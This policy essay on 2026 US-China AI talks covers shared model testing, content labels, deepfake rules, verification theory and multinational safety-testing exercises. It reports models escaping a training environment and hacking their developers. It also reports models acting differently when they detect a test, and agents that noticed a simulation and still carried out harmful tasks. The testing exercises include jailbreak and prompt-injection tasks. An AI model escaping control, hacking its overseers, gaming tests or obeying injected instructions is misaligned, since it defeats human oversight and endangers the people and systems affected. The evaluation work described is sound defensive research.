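# Common AI testing, content labelling and deepfake rules between rival powers: what a technical agreement would require

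## What the rival powers have agreed so far

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and compete over it openly. They also share some of its risks, because models and AI-made media cross borders as easily as other files. In 2026 the two governments opened a dialogue on these risks, which American officials expect to cover how developers test new models before release. China, the European Union and India have each written their own rules for labelling AI-made content. A technical agreement between rivals would connect such efforts so that one country could recognise another's test results or labels.

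The United States and China have no agreement on common AI testing, content labelling or deepfake rules. As of early December 2026, they have held at least one round of dialogue, planned an incident channel through which each government would warn the other of a serious AI event, and made some statements about keeping humans in control. The substance of those statements is hard to judge because the two governments have mostly published separate accounts in different words.

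### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change as the technology advances, so the term is hard to define in a treaty. People abroad can use these models over the internet. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model), anyone can download a copy, and no government can then recall it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and main American negotiator, has complained that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

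An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, with a reported result. Testers might give a model fifty tasks that involve breaking into a practice computer network and count how many it completes. The count depends heavily on how hard the testers worked to get the model to perform at its best. An official in Beijing who reads a score from California therefore learns little from it without knowing how the test was run, even if the same model is already in use in Shanghai.

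Labels mark content as AI-made. An explicit label is something people can see or hear, such as a caption on a video. An implicit label is information in the file, usually metadata, that software can read. If someone makes a clip with a Chinese app and posts it on an Indian platform, the caption may be in Chinese and the platform's software may not recognise the metadata format. Many platforms also strip metadata on upload.

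A watermark in AI-generated content is a hidden statistical pattern, such as tiny shifts in the brightness of pixels or in a model's choice of words. A matching detector can find it, sometimes even in a screenshot, which lacks the original metadata. But the detector usually belongs to the company that built the watermark, and a foreign regulator without access to the detector cannot check for the watermark.

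A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video that falsely shows a real person or event, such as a cloned voice asking for a bank transfer or footage of a battle that never happened. Legal definitions differ. The maker, the person shown, the platform and the audience may live in four countries, in which case a ban in one country would cover only some of them.

### From Geneva to New York

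American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. They shared their concerns but issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The second Trump administration held no AI dialogue with China until September 2026; the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned session as the first.

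The leaders had agreed on the idea at their Beijing summit in mid-May 2026. Before the summit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the two sides could get from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management. The two governments first described the result differently. Bessent, in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), spoke of a coming protocol on AI safety. Five days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced only that the governments would hold a dialogue, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The September texts include only the dialogue, which can consist of talks without the written procedures that a protocol suggests.

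The gap fits a wider pattern. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and called the outcome "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which the Americans presented deals and the Chinese presented a doctrine. Such ambiguity can keep a relationship going, but it is much less useful in a test procedure that two laboratories have to carry out in the same way.

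Each side also presents itself as the stronger party in the talks. Bessent told CNBC that the United States could hold them because "we are in the lead". Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) surveyed Chinese state media and commentators, who said the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had formed in July with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South. These contradictory accounts probably make it easier for both governments to negotiate, but they also make it harder for either to accept a term that looks like a concession at home.

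The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, at the end. Four days after the session, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A Chinese-language report of the same briefing, CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* ("Ministry of Commerce: China and the US hold first dialogue on AI"), names He and Bessent as the two leads.

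The people in charge of the AI talks are also in charge of tariffs. That gives the dialogue seniority and a regular calendar, but also exposes it to trade disputes. Neither lead has special knowledge of how to evaluate a model. A technical agreement would need a tier of specialists below them, and no official text so far provides for one.

### The two September texts

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday night. Xinhua published the Chinese account, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on Saturday, with AI as item seven. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprinted both AI passages, and comparing them shows what the negotiators had and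 had not settled.

| Point | The White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| What the two sides did | "established" it | "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
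| Incident channel | agreed, for "SI incidents" | agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| New name for AI | both leaders accept "super intelligence" | no mention |

The sentences are so similar that the negotiators almost certainly worked from a common draft. Both versions refer to the "next" exchange, which makes sense if the New York session was the first. The differences in verb and date are small, though only "by November" would allow an October meeting.

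The name is a bigger problem. President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration has replaced it with "superintelligence" in official texts since September. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system that outperforms people at nearly everything. A channel for "SI incidents" could therefore cover a faulty customer-service bot under the administration's meaning, but only the most powerful systems, and perhaps none yet built, under the researchers' meaning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese list includes no such agreement. A joint text will need either a clause that makes the two terms equivalent or, better, a definition of the covered systems that uses neither term.

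Neither version defines "incident". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted the omission in the American version and added that in New York the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. That would be a much higher threshold than "AI incidents" in general. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Chinese list separately records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so the AI channel appears to be civilian.

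*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) cites analysts who saw no major breakthrough in the summit but valued it for the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. That seems about right for AI, though none of the groups was on testing or labels.

### Testing enters the agenda

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He presented the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and misunderstandings between the two systems, and warned the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

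This is the year's most important sentence on common testing rules, but it is modest. Exchanging best practices means describing one's methods to the other side. It does not oblige anyone to run a particular evaluation, report the score, or hold back a model that does badly. The sentence also comes from only one government. The Chinese list of September and the Chinese accounts of the next summit do not mention testing before release. Chinese officials may well have agreed to discuss it, but they did not tell their own public so in those texts.

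### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for stronger "communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. He and Trump also agreed to draw up an action plan for the US-China relationship as a whole. Yang and Wang (2026), in the Chinese-language report *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), reported that Trump proposed closer cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence, a remark missing from the English version.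 They used the ordinary Chinese word for AI in reporting Xi's words and a literal translation of "super intelligence" in reporting Trump's. Chinese officials seem content to let the Americans use their own term without adopting it.

Trump described the result differently in an interview with the American network NBC. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", a phrase that appears in neither Chinese account. Asked what "minimum" covered, he answered that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so its exact wording deserves some caution, but the guardrails clearly have no known content. On the same day, Trump also promised to block strong regulation of AI. Still, his position has shifted somewhat since September,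 when, according to Reuters, he was reluctant to add any new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead.

Bessent gave the most specific account of the Shenzhen summit the next day on CNBC. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These rules differ, since a drone that picks a single target on its own would break the first but might comply with the second. The Chinese accounts include Xi's general statement about human control but don't mention the armed forces. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

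It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. EconoTimes still listed it as due on the 17th, but neither the Chinese accounts of Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. There is no public sign of a separate meeting where specialists compared test methods. Trump and Xi next expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting this year.

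Neither version of the September AI passage mentions labels, watermarks or deepfakes, nor do the Chinese accounts of Shenzhen or the press reports of Bessent's speech and interview. A drafter of content rules therefore starts from national laws, with no bilateral text to build on.

### What each government wants

The United States accepts talks between governments but opposes building a common authority. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Stan, Kratsios also rejected "a globalist scheme of control", and the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI. This position rules out an international agency with powers over American companies, but it does not obviously rule out a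 shared file format or a test protocol that each country applies to its own developers.

China asks for more. In May, Guo said that the two countries, as leading AI powers, need to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, and Xi made a similar request in Shenzhen. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) summed up the meeting as a contrast between Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi's call for human control. The two positions do differ, but "human control" is easy to endorse when no test is attached to it. China's public statements on the dialogue do not show whether it would accept checks on its own models.

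The European Union and India have focused on domestic law. The EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI output and disclosure of deepfakes, and it applies to foreign companies that serve European users. India amended its information-technology rules in February 2026 to require labels on synthetic media. China has required both explicit and implicit labels since September 2025. These governments can shape a common practice without negotiating one, because a company that sells in all three markets must follow all three sets of rules.

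### Coordination and collaboration

Diplomats use "cooperation" for both coordination and collaboration. In coordination, two states agree on what to do or how to do it, then each does its own work under its own law and with its own staff. In collaboration, they work together on the same thing, which requires people, data or secrets to pass from one side to the other.

American and Chinese institutes could coordinate on testing by each running an agreed kind of evaluation on their own country's models and then exchanging summaries. To collaborate, they would test one model together, as the testing institutes of allied states have done in joint exercises. On content labelling, two states would coordinate by requiring the same field in a file's metadata and collaborate by pooling their watermark detectors.

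Coordination exposes much less than collaboration, because no foreign tester handles a company's weights and no rival learns the questions in a sensitive test, such as one on biological weapons. It also meets Kratsios's objection, since it needs no central body. But it produces weaker evidence, because each side largely has to take the other's word for what it did, and a state that deliberately ran the evaluation badly would be hard to catch. The exchange of best practices that Bessent described requires less than either, because each side remains free to carry on as before.

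The Chinese account of Shenzhen draws a similar line. In Yang and Wang's report, Xi uses *hezuo* (cooperation) for the two countries' existing joint work on narcotics, the return of illegal migrants, and telephone and online fraud. For AI safety he uses *xietiao* (coordination). One choice of verb is weak evidence, especially as Trump's remark about super intelligence appears with *hezuo*. But a phone scam that uses a cloned voice is both a deepfake and a fraud, and police officers from the two countries already work together on fraud.

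## Choosing subjects on which rivals can agree

Fraud is an easy subject for two rivals to agree on because both want to catch fraudsters and neither has to reveal much to do so. Few subjects in AI are as easy. Both governments would like to stop a terrorist from using a model to design a pathogen, for example, but a frank exchange about how to test for that ability could teach someone how to make one. A negotiator therefore has to weigh the rivals' shared interest in a subject against the information each would have to reveal.

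### Four risks in four kinds of work

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, set out the dangers a state runs when it works on AI safety with a rival. They named four:

- The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, because some methods that make a model safer also make it perform better.
- It could help the rival more than the state itself, a particular worry for whoever is ahead.
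- It could expose secrets from outside AI. Researchers who want to estimate what an AI-run cyberattack would do to a country's networks need to know where those networks are weak.
- It could open a door to sabotage, such as a backdoor hidden in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues looked for these risks in four kinds of work. Verification research is work on ways to check claims about a model or the hardware it runs on. Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure is shared software and computing power, and evaluations are the tests themselves. The researchers judged verification and protocols the easier candidates, but did not advise rivals to avoid the other two.

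Bucknall and colleagues favour joint research on verification methods, which is much easier to accept than an actual inspection. They reason that a checking method usually confirms something the developer has already claimed. A way to prove how much computing power went into a training run, for example, does not make the model more capable. Rivals can also limit a check to agreed facts, as members of the Open Skies Treaty do when they fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre may still notice its security systems, and a partner who helps to design a checking tool could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find the flaws.

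Protocols are easier still to agree on, because the parties only write down what they all already know and no one needs access to a model. The risk is mostly political, since states can push standards bodies to favour their own firms. The two governments could start by defining "incident", which they left undefined in September. A usable definition would have to state what type and size of event a government must report, and to whom.

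Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster, is a difficult subject for rivals because researchers can use it to build something harmful as well as to study safety, and because a partner could tamper with it. General testing software is much less sensitive. For example, sharing Inspect, a program from Britain's AI Security Institute for running evaluations, reveals little about any country's models.

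Evaluations carry more risk, largely because they involve elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and tuning to bring out a model's best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved performance on many tasks and which some developers later wrote into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. An equally effective technique for cyberattack tasks would be just as easy to copy, so a state that shared it might be giving its rival a stronger weapon. Even a scoring scheme can help someone build a dangerous capability by letting them measure their progress.

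This is a problem for common testing, because testers will least want to describe the methods that an official needs to know to interpret a foreign score.

Bucknall and colleagues assessed risks and left the benefits to later work. This gap matters to negotiators because the safest subject may also be the least useful. For example, a protocol that only records common knowledge tells rivals nothing new, but it may not change what any laboratory does.

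### When inspection blocks a deal

Actually checking compliance raises a harder problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) used a mathematical model and historical cases to study why states seldom limit their weapons, even when a deal would save both sides a lot of money. They argue that the difficulty is what inspectors learn beyond whether a state is complying. Fear of cheating alone cannot be the reason, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

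In their model, one state could arm in secret and another watches it. A deal has to meet a transparency requirement and a security requirement. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to make cheating a bad bet:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side measures the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in one period, W − V is how much better success would be for the state than punishment, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side measures what the state stands to lose. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war. The other state can offer this value as a reward and then withdraw it. τ is the chance that monitors notice a programme that has not yet succeeded, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future.

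An invented example, which ignores the discount, shows how much speed matters. W − V is 100, S is 40 and k is 2. If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitors need about an 11 per cent chance of noticing it. If it has a 30 per cent chance of success, they need 57 per cent. Developers can retrain or replace a model quickly and out of sight, so a limit on AI capabilities would probably need very good monitoring.

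To meet the security requirement, monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. The trade-off between detection and security blocks an agreement when a state's own intelligence services cannot detect cheating well enough and the inspections needed to detect it would be more intrusive than the inspected state can safely allow.

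In this model, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Distrust between Washington and Beijing therefore does not rule out an agreement, but much depends on what else inspectors would learn by accident.

A country may resist inspection to protect its security or hide a weakness. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The places they most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspection of its land and air forces because its stocks were dangerously low, a shortage the head of the navy called the "bareness of the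 cupboard". An AI laboratory with poor security or weak safeguards might also resist foreign testers to hide those weaknesses.

Two successes are more encouraging. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could watch the work. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators considered "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile sites, but both sides came to see them as too dangerous. They reached a treaty on intermediate-range missiles after the Americans proposed much narrower access, including a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Technical tools might similarly allow a rival to check the result of an AI model test without revealing the model's design.

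### Limiting what a model can do, or what people do with it

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) extended the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. It compared 24 of them on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armies and economies use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, which exposes a great deal when the technology is also widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and found five cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. The only arms control agreement covering any of the five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

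They also put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control military AI to fail. They suggest instead that states agree on behaviour, so that each can watch for the effects of actions without needing to know who has which technology. The drawback is that a state can respond only after the damage is done.

Their pessimism seems right for a cap on military capabilities. It applies less to a promise to run a safety test, because a state that breaks that promise gains much less than one that secretly builds a weapon. It hardly applies to labels. A regulator in Brussels can make a video with a Chinese app and check for the label without anyone's permission, much as an observer could watch a battleship under construction.

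Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so foreign institutes can test the models without asking permission. But they can do so only after release, and the proposed exchange on testing concerns the period before release. Relying on published weights also leaves an imbalance, since American institutes can examine open Chinese models more closely than Chinese institutes can examine closed American ones.

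### Testing, labels and deepfakes compared

The table uses these ideas to rate ten possible subjects. The ratings are judgements, and those for deepfakes have the weakest basis because Bucknall and colleagues discuss labelling methods but not deepfake law.

| Subject | Shared interest | Information exposed | Ease of checking | Political conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing: help with biological weapons | High, since disease crosses borders | Very high: questions and elicitation could guide a weapon maker | Hard | Low |
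| Testing: cyberattacks | Mixed: both fear criminals, and both want the capability | Very high: attack methods and weak points in networks | Hard | High |
| Testing: escape from human control | High: laboratories in both countries have had incidents | Moderate: containment methods | Hard before release | Low |
| Testing: false answers | Moderate | Low | Easy once a model is public | Low for arithmetic, high for history |
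| Labels: file metadata | High for firms that sell abroad | Low: the format can be public | Easy for an app, harder for a stray file | Moderate if the data identify users |
| Labels: visible marks | Moderate | Very low | Easy | Low |
| Labels: watermark detectors | Moderate | High: forgers could use a detector to practise removal | Hard without the detector | Moderate |
| Deepfakes: fraud | High | Low to moderate: police evidence | Moderate | Low |
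| Deepfakes: sexual images of real people | High | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Deepfakes: politics and war | Low | High if proof of origin relies on spies | Hard | Very high |

The four kinds of testing have little in common besides the name. Bucknall and colleagues recommend subjects such as false or biased answers because, as they rightly say, these tests need no military secrets. But they considered mainly technical factors, and the political disagreements could be severe. For example, the two governments would not agree on the correct answer to any question about Taiwan's status. Testers could keep to subjects such as arithmetic and medicine, where the two sides agree on the facts, but the test would then cover little that either government fears.

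Biological testing has the opposite problem, because both governments have good reason to fear the danger but the best tests are too sensitive to share. They could still act on the danger without sharing tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points to better physical security at biological laboratories. This would have to happen worldwide, and the United States and China would need to lay the foundation for it.

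On cyberattacks, the United States and China share an interest in stopping non-state groups, but not in restricting their own hackers. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported in May that the two delegations were discussing how to keep the most powerful AI models away from "non-state bad actors". Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, cites a report that the US National Security Agency was preparing Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, for offensive operations. He also notes that a suspected Chinese state-linked group used Anthropic's Claude in 2025 to spy on roughly 30 organisations. Either government is unlikely to tell the other how it tests a model's hacking abilities if it means to use them itself.

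Escape from human control looks like the best subject for common testing, because neither the US nor the Chinese government gains from it. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several incidents from the summer of 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also acted outside the limits of their safety tests. As far as is known, neither government ordered any of this.

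This know-how is also less dangerous to share. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can work together on evaluating the systems that monitor and restrain models without the risks of testing the models directly. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to build secure sandboxes (closed environments for testing) and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported his view that such exchanges could improve safety without binding either side to restraints. The exchanges might make good sandboxes more common, but Washington would not learn from them whether a particular Chinese laboratory uses one.

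Labels rate well in the table because they involve few secrets. But a missing label proves little, since the file may not come from an AI model or a platform may have stripped the metadata. Checking whether an app attaches labels is therefore much easier for states than judging whether an unlabelled video that is already spreading was made with AI.

The word "deepfake" also covers very different subjects. Voice-cloning fraud is a crime in both countries, and the victim usually wants to help the police. A fake video of a military clash may be the work of one of the negotiating governments. Even if the other government can prove it, publishing the proof may expose an agent or a phone tap. A first agreement could cover fraud and leave out political fakes, though that would not satisfy anyone worried about elections.

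Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is an example of a poor subject for agreement. American officials wanted it on the agenda for the September talks, according to Khalid. The White House had accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model this way from Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been back on general release for only 15 days when K3 came out. Moonshot credits its own architecture, and Khalid notes that the Trump administration has published no proof. To settle the dispute, Moonshot might have to open its training data, and Anthropic its customer records. The two sides share no interest that would justify that much exposure. Khalid proposes that they agree on conduct instead, such as which civilian infrastructure is off limits and what each should do when an autonomous system does something neither government ordered.

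### The case against talking

Some critics would reject the whole list because they suspect that China would use talks to study American methods, gain time or draw the United States into a system of global control.

The record gives sceptics of such talks some support. The Carnegie Endowment, which favours talks, calls scepticism about the official dialogue "appropriate", and the German Marshall Fund thinks that recent engagement has produced little but frustration. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, criticises arms control more broadly, arguing that Washington grows attached to the process, hesitates to confront breaches and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. An analysis in War on the Rocks is less pessimistic. It finds that arms control is possible in tense times and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

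The charge that talks are used to gather intelligence is true in a sense, and former American officials treat it as a reason to talk. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu said talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. Without them, she warned, the United States would lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

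That argument is a good answer to a sceptic in Washington, but it would alarm Beijing. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state refuses monitoring if it expects the other side to exploit what it sees, and Chu said publicly that such exploitation is part of the attraction. Both sides will collect what they can, so it seems safer to choose subjects where each can tolerate what the other learns. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed something similar at the October event. Under his "selective sharing", the two sides would begin with limited information on incidents, some of it already public, and add to it over time.

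The worry about delay depends on what the talks cover. A common metadata format would not slow either country's AI development, but a binding pause would. Bessent has tied Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American lead, which might suggest that China wants to slow the Americans down. That lead has since shrunk. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in the China Daily report, the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent in early October. With the race this close, both countries would lose more from a binding pause than they would have in January.

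None of the more promising subjects in the table needs an international authority, so the fear of global control that Kratsios and Trump have both voiced matters little here. Voluntary standards often end up in law, but each country would still have to pass that law itself.

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, offers a more practical objection. Asked at the Brookings event whether arms control suited AI at this stage, he said "the short answer is no", because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He would start with standards, principles and guidelines, a similar conclusion to the one Bucknall and colleagues reached by different reasoning.

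China may be open to this, since Quartz (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, said in July that Beijing wanted technical engagement on AI more than political talks. It is less clear which agencies would do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) lists the Treasury, the State Department, the National Security Agency and several other US bodies with some role in governing frontier AI, and finds that none of them is clearly responsible for model evaluation. China has a similar problem with its own ministries and security services. Each country will have to decide which agency's test to offer before the two can compare tests.

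## Writing a test that two countries would run the same way

Suppose each government has an agency measure how often its country's best model gives unsafe answers to prompts in Mandarin. One agency reports 12 per cent and the other 17. The first model may be safer, but the gap could also come from chance, a translator's choice of verb or different definitions of "unsafe". The agencies can tell only if they agreed beforehand on a written test detailed enough for both to run the same way. Even institutes from friendly countries, which have tried this three times, found it difficult.

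### The network and its pilot

These institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which the United States founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the network's coordinator in 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

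In the pilot exercise of November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The institutes also learned from the early exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", a lesson quoted in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

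### The multilingual exercise

In February 2025, nine of the members examined whether models' safeguards hold up outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The models were Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 27B. Both have published weights and are now far behind the frontier.

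The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaking attempts, meant to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Another 148 concerned private information, and 100 each covered intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations, which native speakers checked. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, while Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese runs on slightly different computer set-ups. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) rated each answer as acceptable or not, and people at the institutes then did the same. Where the two disagreed, the human rating counted.

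On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Mandarin, they handled only 65 and 67 per cent of these acceptably, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model managed only about half. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages.

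How often the judge model disagreed with people matters more than these scores for anyone drafting a common test. The disagreement rate exceeded 5 per cent in six of the ten languages and reached 18.9 per cent in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though the tested model then gave the harmful information.

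Human evaluators also disagreed. In some cases a model repeated a password from the prompt, apparently by accident. The Chinese-language evaluator counted this as a successful attack and the English-language evaluator did not. Canada's team, which scored the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, found that some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer made sense for that purpose. Australia scored the Mandarin answers. An institute in Beijing might well have scored them differently, so a shared Mandarin test would need a scoring guide that both governments had accepted, prompt by prompt if necessary.

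### The agent exercise

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Nine members tested agents in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two separate strands of this work.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages, again including Mandarin. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and to pass, the agent had to refuse. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hostile instruction, which it had to ignore. Others were vague, such as a request to email someone when the address book held two people with that name, and the agent had to ask which person the user meant. The tools were simulated, so no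 real money or data was at risk.

One model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other 23 per cent. These scores combine unsafe acts with other failures. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some of the vague tasks, if it could not work its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. Two governments comparing such scores would need unsafe acts and technical failures counted separately, because otherwise a badly built model could look more dangerous than a capable one.

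The judge models did worse than in the multilingual exercise. One disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. In one task the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter, so a single correction for leniency would have made the Mandarin scores less accurate.

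Translation was also harder because the institutes had to translate software as well as text. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, and a few went ahead with the harmful task while warning against doing it in real life, so it is hard to know what they would have done with a real bank account.

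Britain led the other strand, on cyberattacks, with the EU AI Office and Australia also running tests. This was closer to a controlled experiment on the test itself. The institutes gave two models 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, with ten attempts at each puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time:

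- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average Intercode score by about 39 per cent. The other model hardly changed, probably because its other settings already limited randomness.
- Doubling the token limit achieved almost nothing. One model ran out of tokens in 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself.
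- Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no clear effect on success overall. When an agent lost one tool, it usually found a way to do the same thing with another, at a much higher cost in tokens.
- The choice of benchmark mattered more than any setting. Both models solved more than half of Intercode and only about a tenth of Cybench.

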